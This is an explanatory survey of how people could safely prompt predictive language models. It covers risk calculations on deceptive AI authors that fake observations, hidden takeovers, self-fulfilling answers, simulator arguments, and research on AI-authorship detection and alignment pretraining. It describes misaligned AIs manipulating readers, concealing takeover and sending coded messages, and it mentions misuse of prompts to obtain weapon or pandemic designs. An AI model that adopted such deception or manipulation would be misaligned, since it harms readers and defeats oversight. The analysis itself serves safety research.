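Lucassen and Hubinger accepted the calculation but thought people should still use such predictions. They compared the risk of a manipulated prediction with two others: running out of time before somebody else builds a dangerous AI, and causing a disaster through a drastic attempt to prevent one. In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, they judged the risk from predictions to be very small, because nobody was using models in this way. They suggested that people could accept more of this risk to reduce the larger ones.

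They reason that people who have to avoid several independent failures can improve their chances by shifting risk from the most likely failure to the least likely one. Suppose the chance of running out of time is 50% and the chance of a manipulated prediction is 1%. The chance of avoiding both is 0.50 × 0.99 = 49.5%. If heavier use of predictions reduced the first risk to 45% and raised the second to 6%, the chance of success would rise to 0.55 × 0.94 = 51.7%. Shifting risk point for point keeps helping until the two risks are equal.

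They also compared asking a model what would happen if a plan had succeeded with carrying out the plan in reality. Let n be the probability, before any condition, that the predicted world contains no deceptive AI, and let c be the probability that the plan succeeds in such a world. On their assumptions, the chance that the model's answer comes from a genuine success is

nc / (nc + 1 − n)

With n = 99%, a research plan that has a 9% chance of working in reality gives a 90% chance of a genuine answer. The model in effect discards the worlds where the plan fails for ordinary reasons, leaving mostly genuine successes and a few worlds with an AI. Rearranging the formula shows that asking beats acting whenever c, the plan's chance of success, is less than 2 − 1/n. Asking is therefore better for any plan with less than about a 99% chance of success when n = 99%, but only for plans below 33% when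 n = 60%. It is never better when n is 50% or lower.

Lucassen and Hubinger also argue that a condition is never worth using if its probability is below the odds of a deceptive AI multiplied by the odds of success by other means. If the baseline chance of a deceptive AI is 1%, a team with an even chance of success without the model should not ask for anything less likely than about 1%. A team with only a 20% chance could go down to about 0.25%, where the AI would be the author 80% of the time. They add that nobody should go near this limit without extraordinary confidence in the forecasts.

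The comparison is favourable partly because the calculation assumes that the model predicts perfectly, that a written answer is worth as much as a plan that actually worked, and that the user's own world does not already contain the AI. It also treats an ordinary failure as equally bad as a manipulated answer, which it assumes rules out further attempts. But people can usually try another research plan after one fails. Counting those further attempts raises the value of acting and reduces the range of plans for which asking is better.

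The value of n also changes with time. Lucassen and Hubinger noted that it could fall below 50% if a model had to learn from sufficiently recent data, because that data would contain more evidence of powerful AIs. Their advice to ask depended on the model still assigning such AIs a low probability.

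## Asking about worlds with fewer or safer AIs

A user cannot change the probability a model assigns to a deceptive AI already existing, but can choose which world to ask about. Hubinger and colleagues discuss several ways of wording a prompt so that the likely author of the answer is still a human, or at least a harmless AI. Most of these add details to the prompt, and each detail makes the described world less likely, so an AI that fakes observations becomes a better explanation for what the prompt describes.

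The simplest approach adds no conditions to the prompt and asks only about the near future, before anyone has had time to build a new misaligned AI. Predictions a few days to a week ahead might still be usable when dangerous AI is close, though Hubinger and colleagues call even this quite risky. They suggest using such predictions to find out which arguments would persuade AI developers to slow down, but warn that the same method could produce convincing arguments for false claims. A week is also too short for most research, and a prompt that describes a great discovery made within a week again raises the suspicion that an existing AI made it.

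### Events that slow AI down

Questions about a more distant date are safer if AI has advanced slowly in the meantime. The prompt could describe a disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown in international supply chains, a catastrophic solar flare or an AI winter (a long slump in AI research), even if nobody wants the event to happen. In the most extreme example from Hubinger and colleagues, a nuclear war sets civilisation back, but enough AI safety researchers survive to continue their work for many years with no risk of anyone building a dangerous AI. The user then reads the predicted research in a world where the war never took place.

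A prompt can contain only observations, such as news reports of ruined factories. These reports don't affect an AI that already exists and can fake them, so the risk cannot fall below the probability that such an AI already exists. In an earlier example, a deceptive AI had a 1% chance of already existing and a 2% chance of arising in each later year, and people had a 40% chance of solving the alignment problem within 30 years if no such AI appeared. A solution published within 30 years was then 68% likely to be the AI's work. The prompt could also report a disaster at the start of the period that cuts the chance of a new deceptive AI to 5% over the 30 years.

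| Chance the model gives to the disaster | Chance that a deceptive AI wrote the solution |
|---|---|
| Prompt mentions no disaster | 68% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 96% |

In the second row, the AI already exists in 100 of every 10,000 worlds, where it fakes both the disaster and the solution. The disaster really happens in 1,980 of the others. A new AI appears in 99 of these, and people solve the problem in 752 of the rest. An AI is therefore responsible in 199 of the 951 worlds that match the prompt. In the last row, the disaster happens without the AI's help in only about ten worlds, far fewer than the 100 with faked reports. Conditioning on the disaster lowers the risk if the disaster's probability is above about 1.3%, slightly more than the baseline, and raises it otherwise.

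The risk depends on the model's estimate of the disaster's probability, not the user's. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that understands international politics well enough to consider a nuclear war extremely unlikely. A user who put the chance of war at 5% would expect a 40% risk from the prompt above, but if the model put the chance at 0.1%, the risk would be 96%.

Adding more events to a scenario delays AI for longer but makes the scenario less likely. The United States might ban the export of chip designs, which would delay AI by a few years while new factories were built. During the delay, a religion that finds dignity only in human work might spread and turn people away from AI altogether. If the ban has a 20% chance and the religion has a 5% chance given the ban, the chance of both is 1%, which already equals the baseline in the example.

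### Worlds that build AI by a trusted method

An aligned AI would also be a safe author, so a prompt could describe a world in which every major laboratory builds AI by a method the user trusts. Hubinger and colleagues mention whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, as one candidate. But if people already knew a good method, they could use it, so asking a model helps only if the prompt adds something the real world lacks, such as closer cooperation between laboratories or more thorough testing.

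A user without a method in mind could describe an announcement that some technique has succeeded, with few technical details. How the model explains the announcement depends on the probability it already gives that the technique works. Suppose the baseline is 1%, the deceptive AI would always arrange such an announcement, and laboratories have a 5% chance of announcing success by mistake. If the model gives the technique a 50% chance of working, the announcement is about 89% likely to be correct. If it gives the technique a 0.1% chance, there is about an 82% chance that the announcement is a mistake, about a 17% chance that the AI arranged it, and less than a 2% chance that it is correct.

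A prompt that mainly tries to exclude AI can also include a trusted alignment method as a backstop, so that if the model predicts an AI author anyway, that AI is more likely to be aligned. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach can't be the main strategy until somebody has a very good idea of how to align powerful agents, and in 2023 they believed that nobody did.

### Many short questions

Near-term questions limit how far the predicted research can advance. To compensate, users could ask about the parts of a problem separately. Suppose a problem has four independent parts, people have a 50% chance of finishing each part within a year, and the baseline chance that an AI wrote the answer is 1%. If one prompt describes a world where people have finished all four, the chance that an AI wrote the answer is 14%. With four separate prompts, the chance is 2% for each answer, and about 8% that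 an AI wrote at least one.

Dividing easy work increases the risk, because each draw is another chance of encountering an AI that already exists. If people had a 90% chance of finishing each of four parts, one prompt for all the work would carry a 1.5% risk, while four separate prompts would carry a combined risk of 4.4%. Dividing work into four parts reduces the risk only if people's chance of finishing each part is below about 63%. These figures assume the draws are independent.

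Some research cannot be divided because each step depends on the one before. Pasting the first answer into the next prompt raises the risk because the model must account for a year's research appearing overnight. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this rules out most schemes in which copies of a model build on each other's partial answers.

The user can avoid the problem by reading the first answer and writing a new question that does not quote it. The new prompt is then no more unusual than any other question about the coming year. The user still has to trust the first answer, since a flaw planted in it could influence what the user asks next.

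### Asking what to ask, and asking for less

Users could also ask the model what to put in their prompts. People are more likely to make progress on wording prompts than to solve the whole alignment problem, so the model is more likely to predict a human author. If the baseline chance of an AI author is 1%, a document that people would produce with a 30% chance has about a 3% risk of being AI-written, compared with 91% for one they would produce with a 0.1% chance. But the predicted researchers might report that they know of no safe way to use such models, and a laboratory that had used up its lead over competitors to build one would have wasted that lead. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want people to work on the question themselves first, which also makes the model more likely to predict that human researchers succeed.

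Users should never ask for more than the model can do. Suppose a model's best work only matches what people would have a 10% chance of writing. Prompting it for something they would have a 0.1% chance of writing raises the risk that it predicts an AI's work from 9% to 91%, and the answer gets no better. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from most to least likely, measuring the quality of the answers down the list, and stopping when quality no longer improves. However, measuring quality doesn't identify the author, so a deceptive AI's research plan might score higher than an honest one and lead the user to continue down the list.

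Even modest conditions can be useful. A model could imitate a particular researcher who is well rested and in a good mood, and a long run of such days might produce far more than that person normally does. More ambitiously, Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful prompts could safely draw out whatever a group of highly capable people could achieve in about five years under perfect circumstances. For work beyond what humans could do, the model has to predict an AI author, however the prompt is worded.

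Before releasing a new AI system, its makers could ask a predictive model what the world will look like afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues would not trust a prediction that everything will be fine, but they would probably trust one that the world will be ruined, even if an AI might have shaped it. The test misses an AI that can keep the world looking normal after it takes over. It could also mislead the makers if another AI in the predicted world tried to discredit a safe competitor.

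### Recreating the erasure event in a prompt

A model that predicts the future may take into account how people will react to its answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke dealt with this by actually hiding some answers, and a prompt could try to get the same effect by describing a world in which people ignore what the model writes. But few people would build a powerful predictor and then ignore it, so the model might infer that a deceptive AI had taken over.

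Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that people actually commit to ignoring the model's answer whenever a true random number generator produces a certain number. The prompt describes people who made this commitment and then saw that number come up. The commitment is not surprising, because the model can have information showing that its makers were willing to make it. An AI also can't influence a truly random number, so even a rare result should not be evidence that an AI exists.

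But the prompt contains only a report of the draw. An AI might have broken into the generator, or tricked people into believing that an ordinary program was truly random. Suppose the number comes up one time in 1,000 and the baseline risk is 1%. If no AI could fake the result, the risk would stay at 1%. If one deceptive AI in 100 could and would fake it, the risk would be 10%, and if one in ten could and would, the risk would be about 50%. A more common number is safer. If it came up half the time, the risk would rise only to about 2%, even if a deceptive AI would always fake it. But because the commitment has to be real, users would then have to ignore half of their answers.

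The people in the predicted world may also behave differently because they suspect they are in a simulation. If a result is unlikely in reality but certain to occur in a simulation, seeing it is evidence that they are in one.

Even if people ignore one model's answer, another predictive model may predict what that answer would have been, and people may read the second model's forecast. The ignored answer then affects the world, and the first model can again choose among self-fulfilling answers. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should therefore contain no powerful AIs, not only no malign ones. That condition is much less likely, so it raises more suspicion.

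*Underspecification of Oracle AI* includes a less demanding alternative, in which the model imagines that a simpler system with a fixed set of answers has replaced it. The predicted world stays close to the real one, and people there have less reason to build a replacement. A commenter proposed imagining a law of nature under which nobody can ever read an oracle's answer, so that a second oracle would be useless. No one knows how to train a model to reason this way, and a prompt made of observations cannot establish a law of nature.

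### The Scientist AI's counterfactual questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar idea for a proposed system called the Scientist AI, which would learn theories that explain its data and use them to calculate the probability that a statement is true. To prevent self-fulfilling answers, a user could add to any question the assumption that the answer has no effect on reality, for example because someone deletes it immediately. The assumption doesn't have to be true, but it must be consistent with what the system has learned.

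Inconsistent assumptions are dangerous because they leave the right answer undefined. The probability of Y given X is

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If the training data rule X out, the fraction is 0/0 and every answer fits the training objective equally well, so a hidden goal inside the system could determine which answer it gives. This happens, for example, when the data show that people read an answer on 1 May and a question assumes that they deleted it instead. A real commitment to delete one answer in 1,000 at random would avoid this for future questions, because P(X) would be 0.001.

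Consistency is a weaker requirement than the one Hubinger and colleagues reached. A condition with a one-in-a-million probability is consistent and has a single correct answer. But if the baseline chance that an AI controls the world is 1%, and that AI would fake the condition, then a Scientist AI working as designed would still give the correct answer, which describes a world that an AI almost certainly controls.

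The 2025 design has a second safeguard, in which another copy of the system estimates whether showing the first copy's answer to people in the real world would cause harm or violate ethical rules. If so, the answer stays hidden, but the second copy cannot change it. Like the guardrail in the group's later work, this could stop a misaligned AI's text from reaching readers only if the second copy recognised the danger.

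In 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave the checking system a larger role and relied less on imagined worlds. Their predictor estimates what would happen if people saw each possible answer. If several answers would come true, as with Heitzig's startup founder, separate code picks one by explicit rules that people can audit. If none would, it can pick the one that comes closest. The checking system compares the odds of a specified harm with and without releasing the answer, and applies a limit to the logarithm of their ratio. A limit of 0.1 lets one answer raise the odds by about 10%. Seven such answers could together double the odds if their effects added up, so Bengio and colleagues use a separate limit for the whole deployment to judge whether a predictor is dangerous or safe.

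The 2026 design also separates facts from claims. Its training data would record that the Flat Earth Society made a certain statement, and whether the statement is true would be a separate question. Users of a language model can describe only a report that no misaligned AI exists, which an AI could fake, but a user of this predictor could in principle condition on the absence of misaligned AI as a fact. That condition would have to be consistent with the data, so nobody could safely assume away a misaligned AI that the data showed to exist. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting raw text into records that separate facts from claims must achieve, but they provide no algorithm for doing so. They also assume that factual questions will keep their meaning in fields with few verified facts, which is still to be tested.

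### Data that might come from a simulation

A model may give some probability to the hypothesis that a future AI is generating its data inside a simulation. Its predictions will then include any changes it predicts the simulation's operator will make, which could come at any moment. A misaligned AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor. The real predictor would never receive a message from that AI, but might give a high probability to being one of the simulated copies.

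Hubinger and colleagues see no way for a prompt to rule out the possibility that the model is in a simulation, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in one. Unlikely conditions make the problem worse. If the model assigns a 0.1% probability to being in a simulation that could show it anything, a condition that would otherwise have a 0.1% chance raises that probability to about 50%. This possibility therefore places a separate limit on how unlikely a condition can be. Conditioning on events that slow AI down does not lower this limit. Asking about an earlier date does not lower it either, although it can lower the baseline.

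Whether simulations affect a model's predictions depends on what the model has learned to predict. It might predict only what the physical process that collected its training data would record. A simulated copy of that process would then be irrelevant, since it is a different process. Alternatively, the model might treat the source of its data as unknown and make predictions that account for every possible source, including simulations.

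Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an extreme version of the second case in 2016. His argument concerns the universal prior, a theoretical ideal of prediction. It considers every computer program that can reproduce the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws, where intelligent beings may evolve. These beings could reproduce somebody's data exactly, then change the output when a false prediction would benefit them.

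*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives two reasons why hidden goals may be unlikely. First, a theory with hidden goals needs a longer description, and ten extra bits divide its weight by 1,024. Second, hidden goals would tend to make predictions worse, particularly in a neural network with little computing power to spare, because any computation used for plotting would reduce accuracy elsewhere. The paper's conclusion is cautious and calls for more research.

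The reply about length is strongest against a theory of our own world with an agent added to it. In Christiano's argument, the agents need no description of their own, because they evolve from simple laws. The honest theory also needs extra bits to pick out the model's data from everything else in our universe. Nobody knows the real lengths, but if the honest program took 1,000 bits and the simulators' program took 990, the simulators' program would have 1,024 times the weight.

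The reply about computing power is stronger for real systems, since no neural network can run whole universes. But a model might reason about simulators without running any universes itself. Hubinger and colleagues hope training will not make models represent the possibility of simulators, because this would not help them predict their training data. They worry that a model which searches very generally for explanations would find it anyway. A model could also decide to ignore simulators on principle, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail, but that would make it more like an agent than a predictor. They think confidence on this point will probably require tools for inspecting a model's internals.

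The 2026 work does not settle the matter either. Bengio and colleagues also favour a prior that gives more weight to shorter theories, and they expect few of those theories to contain the coordinated machinery that a difficult harm would need. But their theorem is about how rarely training produces a dangerous approximation of the ideal predictor. It assumes that the ideal predictor is itself safe behind the checking system, which would be false if simulators had enough weight in the prior.

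### Careful and careless users

A safe way of wording prompts protects only the people who use it. Training a powerful model is expensive, so Hubinger and colleagues expect most developers to copy whatever the leading one has done. Trying a new prompt costs almost nothing, so people have less reason to copy a safe one. Somebody might ask about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or look up share prices for the year they plan to retire, and read a text that a misaligned AI wrote to manipulate them.

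Suppose a careful team asks 100 questions with a 0.1% risk each, for a total risk of about 10%. If one colleague then asks for an alignment solution from 30 years ahead and mentions no disaster, as in the first row of the table, the total rises to about 71%. Filters could block the most obviously unsafe prompts, but a rival laboratory would not have to install them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think that whoever first has such a model must quickly use it to reduce the overall danger, for example through a large advance in AI safety or better coordination between developers. They consider this one of the greatest difficulties with the approach.

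People with bad intentions can also use the prompts that keep AIs out of the predicted world. A government could ask for weapon designs from a world where global war had prevented the development of advanced AI. A terrorist group could ask about a pandemic that had prevented it, and then try to make the virus.

Careful users can also cause trouble for one another. When people act on predictions, their actions may look strange to anyone who doesn't know the reason. Later models that learn of these actions will give slightly more probability to a hidden AI manipulating events, which further limits how unlikely the conditions in future prompts can be. Hubinger and colleagues advise choosing actions that look reasonable, and preferring a few with broad effects to many with narrow ones.

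## Whether trained models predict the future or an AI author

The risk calculations for language models assume that a model given a future date predicts that future, and that it counts AI systems among the possible authors of a text. In 2023 the evidence for both assumptions came from a few informal trials on GPT-3.5 models. Tests from 2024 to 2026 strongly support the assumption about AI authors, but the evidence about future dates is mixed.

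### The GPT-3.5 trials

Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "The future of AI". It wrote five bland paragraphs and then added, "This article was written by an AI writer." They took this as a sign that the model gave most of its probability to an AI author by the end of the article. When they put "This article was written by" directly after the title, the model gave the author's name as Sophia. The model's own prose may have changed its prediction, or a credit at the end of an article may be more typical of AI text.

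Hubinger and colleagues were cautious about this sample because OpenAI had fine-tuned the model after pretraining, which might have taught it to describe itself as an AI. They also got different text when they later reran the same prompt at a setting that should have made the output repeatable.

In another trial, Hubinger and colleagues showed a GPT-3.5 model excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 and accepted the same article with an earlier date. But it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept it when dated 2100, and it accepted reports of midterm election victories in years without midterms. When told to write from a future date, it still tended to use "today" for its own present. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction, and guessed that the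 models of the time described an altered present rather than predicting a future.

The risk would change if a model treated a textbook dated 2050 as something already on the internet, because the most likely author would then be a person who made up the date. In the earlier example of a textbook title that might be an April Fools' joke, a 5% chance of a spoof left about a one in six chance that the AI was the author. If the chance of fiction were 50%, the chance that the AI was the author would fall to about 2%, and nearly all the answers would be fiction.

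Hubinger and colleagues suggested two ways to make models predict the future. Developers could train on texts in order of date, so that each new text is later than everything the model has already trained on. They could also label every training text with its true date and web address, so that users could ask for a page from a trusted site with a future date. Either method would make the predictions more useful, but the predictions would also reflect any misaligned AI that the model expects to arise before the date being predicted.

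### A present fixed by the training data

A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, distinguishes the years covered by its training data from later ones. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave 13 base models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of past verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). They took a model's implied present to be the first year for which past verbs are no longer more probable. On average, this year fell within 0.85 years of the end of the model's training data.

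Stating a date in the prompt does little to change the year a model treats as the present. van Adrichem and colleagues gave a small fine-tuned model every year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. Asked for the year, it repeated the stated one in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its verb tenses matched the stated year in only 1.7%. The present implied by its tenses always fell between 2019 and 2030. Among nine models from two other families, the best used tenses that matched 53% of the stated years, and the rest matched fewer than 40%. Fine-tuning on text with every year shifted by a fixed amount also mostly failed to move the implied present.

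This is consistent with the 2023 observation about the word "today". A prompt that gives the year as 2040 may change the date a model states when asked, while the model still writes as if the present were near the end of its training data. However, the test covers only verb choice after a few words, and a model that treats 2040 as the future could still predict what will happen then.

Fiction can also contain forecasts. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events of 2022, after the models' training data ended in September 2021. They asked either for a direct prediction or for a story in which characters looked back on the events. Across 100 prompts, the stories made GPT-4's forecasts significantly more accurate. The gain may not reflect better foresight, because the direct questions may have drawn more cautious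 answers. Still, a model that treats a future document as fiction may fill it with its predictions, including predictions about other AIs.

### Assistants that doubt the date

AI assistants with web search regularly retrieve real text written after their training. In late 2025 the researcher Andrej Karpathy could not persuade Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed it news articles and Wikipedia entries, and it replied that he had generated them with AI and listed the "dead giveaways" that they were fake. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model editing a newsletter from November 2025 as if it described an imagined future, partly because the model treated GPT-5 as fictional.

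The problem lasted into 2026. jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, quotes reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote before answering questions about current events. The model described real search results as satire, simulated, or part of a test. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable because it went along with what it took to be a hypothetical.

These mistakes resemble the reasoning in the risk calculation, where an unlikely observation is evidence of a joke, a simulation or an AI author. In Karpathy's exchange, the suspected AI was only a prankster's tool. A commenter on a Google DeepMind research post reported a more worrying case from a project called AI Village, where an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was working as an agent. It wrote that it had "irrefutable proof" of a hostile, intelligent adversary manipulating its environment. One agent's fixation is weak evidence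 about predictive models in general, but it shows a language model blaming a hidden enemy for what it observes.

Gemini's disbelief about documents dated 2026 comes mostly from the answers used in fine-tuning, so the base model might treat the same documents differently. In the research post, a Google DeepMind team reports measuring this disbelief with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of such documents. The team then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts taken from the training data of Olmo, an open model without the problem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model doubted the dates. When the answers came from Olmo's own data, it largely did not.

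### Recognising AI writing

Current models are very good at telling whether an AI wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model read a single document, without web access or examples, and judged whether a person or an AI had written the prose and come up with the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o scored 55% for prose and 54% for ideas, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94% and 97%. False positives were rare. In a larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon attributed the prose of one of 9,687 human documents to an AI.

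The date of a document had little effect on the strongest models. Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026, and each of three leading models changed at most four verdicts on either question, no more than when given the same prompt twice. The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 29 of its verdicts on ideas from human to AI. The test also included 1,000 real news articles published after all the models were released. Of the articles that a commercial detector judged human-written, the leading models called only 0.5% to 5% AI-written, so they did not share Gemini 3's tendency to dismiss recent news as generated.

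The wording of a long document provides much more evidence about whether an AI wrote it than its date does. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that an AI wrote a document, and the wording is 1,000 times as likely to come from a person. The probability of an AI author falls to about 0.001%. If a later date raises the starting probability to 50%, the wording still lowers it to 0.1%, so the model still attributes the document to a person. But someone asking for a predicted document supplies only a title, a date and perhaps some praise, and the style of that prompt may not offset the rise from 1% to 50%. The results of Desai and colleagues therefore do not show that dates are unimportant in a short prompt.

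Desai and colleagues tested assistants that answered a direct question, and a base model might not use the same knowledge when it continues a text. Using that knowledge would help it predict the next word, though, since the next word depends partly on who is writing. Accuracy was also closely correlated with a model's general capability, which suggests that stronger predictors will take AI authors into account more reliably.

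A model might recognise its own writing. Hubinger and colleagues worried about this because, if a model infers that it is predicting itself, almost any continuation is correct, as with self-fulfilling forecasts. Language models often continue their own writing, because during sampling each word they produce becomes part of the input for predicting the next.

Earlier studies found that models had little ability to recognize their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) had ten models write 100 samples each, then asked every model whether it had written a given text, and which of the ten had. The paper's subtitle calls the result "incapability". *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tried a simpler signal, assuming that a model's own text would be more predictable to it than a person's. In a test on 8,192 news articles with human-written summaries, this assumption largely failed for Ministral-3-8B-Instruct,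 for which the human summaries tended to be more predictable than its own.

In the tests by Desai and colleagues, however, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight developers, and models usually mistook text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. Naming a company is easier than identifying a specific model, but a system with this ability could often tell that a passage came from one of its own developer's models.

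### What the training data teach about AI authors

If a model does predict an AI author, the danger depends on what kind of AI it predicts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training data make a difference. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments), varying only the material about AI. Each model then answered questions as an AI assistant, choosing between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help it gain resources, avoid shutdown or protect its goals. For two of the models, about 1% of the data consisted of added synthetic documents about AIs in situations like those in some of the questions.

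| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions matched to the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories and reports of misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories and reports of aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text and the one trained on extra misaligned examples were not far from that, and the extra misaligned examples had no effect on the other questions. Descriptions of AIs behaving well had a large effect, which persisted after fine-tuning. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on those descriptions chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on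 ordinary text.

These percentages suggest that developers can change the probability that an AI author would be deceptive, though they don't measure that probability. In an invented example, a model assigns a 50% chance that an AI wrote a document and a 40% chance that such an AI would be deceptive. The reader then has a 20% risk of getting text modeled on a deceptive AI. If training on better examples cut the 40% to 10%, the risk would fall to 5%. The forecast might become less accurate, since real future AIs may be worse than those in the training documents. The text would still be safer to read, because it depends on the model's predictions of what an AI would write, even if those predictions are wrong.

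The experiment is limited because Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per kind of data, and because small models choosing between two actions are very different from a superintelligence that stages events to deceive its readers. A model that expects ordinary assistants to behave well might still expect a hidden AI that has taken over the world to behave badly.

Assistants also seem to take ideas about AI motives from fiction. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard goal of the rogue AI in stories and thought experiments. They think it very unlikely that anything in the later training rewarded this goal.

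### Whether an assistant is still a predictor

The calculations in earlier sections apply to a system that estimates what text would appear. Commercial assistants start out this way, but developers then train them with reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if they earn high rewards from human raters or automatic checks. Hubinger and colleagues proposed that the result may still be a predictive model, conditioned on a situation that would produce highly rated text. They called this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and considered it plausible but uncertain.

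The idea has a mathematical basis in work by Korbak and others. If training rewards a model but also penalises it for moving away from the base model's probabilities, then in the ideal case the new probability of a text x is

P_new(x) ∝ P_base(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward playing the role of evidence. Suppose the base model gives a 1% chance to an answer of a kind only an AI would write, and raters score it three points above the human alternatives. At β = 1, its probability rises to about 17%, at β = 0.5 to about 80%, and without any penalty to 100%. On this account, rewarding answers better than people could write works like asking for an extraordinary document, since it shifts the model towards an AI author.

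Under the formula, two answers with equal rewards should keep their relative probabilities, but in practice trained models often settle on one good answer and stop producing others. The reward also doesn't determine which situation the model predicts. A model rewarded for helpfulness might be predicting a helpful AI, an AI that pretends to be helpful, or a helpful text, and all three could earn the same ratings.

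Hubinger and colleagues described two ways training might produce an agent with goals of its own. To predict people, a base model needs some ability to represent planning, and reinforcement learning might keep this ability and strip away the rest, leaving a system that plans toward its own goals. Training might also favor a simple goal combined with a general skill at working out what raters want, because this might take less information to store than a detailed description of a helpful character. They suggested mixing further pretraining into the reinforcement learning, so that the model has to remain a good general predictor.

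Marks and colleagues argue for a version of the predictor view, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They contrast two extremes: a model that works like an operating system, running the Assistant without aims of its own, and a "masked shoggoth", an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. They are unsure how complete their account is and how larger models or different training might change the answer.

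Some experiments fit the predictor view well. Models trained to write insecure code that users didn't ask for later express a wish to harm people, but this effect disappears if users ask for insecure code in the training prompts. This makes sense if each training answer serves as evidence about the Assistant's character, because writing bad code on request is not a sign of malice. Anthropic also found a pattern of internal activity, the Assistant Axis, that looked very similar in base models and in the assistants made from them. In the base models, it was already linked to human roles such as therapists and coaches.

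The similarity is not conclusive, because internal patterns might look much the same before and after training even if training had turned a predictor's model of human planning into the system's own planning. Marks and colleagues also say that patterns carried over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make them seem more important than they are. Much of the evidence comes from models that received less reinforcement learning than the leading assistants do. Tice and colleagues, for instance, left out training on tasks with checkable answers, a kind of training they describe as common at the leading laboratories.

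If an assistant is still a predictor, careful prompts can affect which author it predicts, but in an ordinary request that author is already an AI, the Assistant. Somebody who asks a chatbot for the alignment textbook of 2050 gets the Assistant's attempt at one, so the reader depends first on the Assistant's honesty. Its makers can test that more easily than the motives of an unknown AI in 2050. A hidden author becomes the larger concern when a user asks for an accurate prediction of what somebody else will publish. If an honest Assistant expected a misaligned AI to have written the textbook, it could still reproduce that AI's arguments, as the counterfactual oracle does, but it could also warn the reader.

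If the assistant is an agent with goals of its own, describing a safer world in the prompt does not make the assistant safe, because it can still write whatever serves those goals. It might also respond to a future AI's offer of a reward, as the oracles in Armstrong's chain did, whereas a pure predictor has no goals that a reward could serve. Marks and colleagues describe a related warning sign. If the author of a story used the numbers in a character's speech to send coded messages to readers, the speech would no longer be an attempt to portray the character. Similar coded messages in an assistant's forecasts would be strong evidence against the predictor view.

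## Training on past or human-written text only

No prompt can bring the risk of an AI author below the baseline probability the model learned from its training data. Hubinger and colleagues therefore also considered changing the data. A developer could train a model only on text from before powerful AI existed and never ask it about any date later than the present. Or the developer could keep recent text but remove anything an AI wrote, hoping the model learns never to expect AI writing.

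### Moving the baseline back

A model trained only on past text starts from the probability that a deceptive AI existed at its cutoff, the date its training text ends, instead of today's probability. Suppose a model trained on text up to 2026 gives a 1% probability that a deceptive AI already exists, and a model with a 2019 cutoff gives 0.01%. If a deceptive AI would be certain to produce a particular document and people would produce it one time in 1,000, the chance that an AI wrote it is about 91% for the first model and 9% for the second.

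The 9% applies to a document dated 2019. If the user asks the same model about 2026, its prediction must also account for AIs that could have appeared in the seven years since its data ends. If the model assigns that a probability of one in 1,000 per year, the risk returns to about 88%. At one in 10,000 per year, it is about 44%. The benefit of training only on older text therefore depends on the probability the model assigns to a takeover, and text from 2019 already includes forum posts about misaligned AIs.

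The cutoff also limits how much research a user can get. A user in 2026 who asks only about dates up to the present can get at most seven years of work from the 2019 model, and the model's most likely predictions for those years will resemble the research people actually did. To get something new, the user has to alter history in the prompt, for example by stating that governments began to fund alignment research heavily in 2019. Each change makes the described history less likely. An earlier cutoff allows a longer span and gives a lower baseline, but the model will have been trained on less text about the subject.

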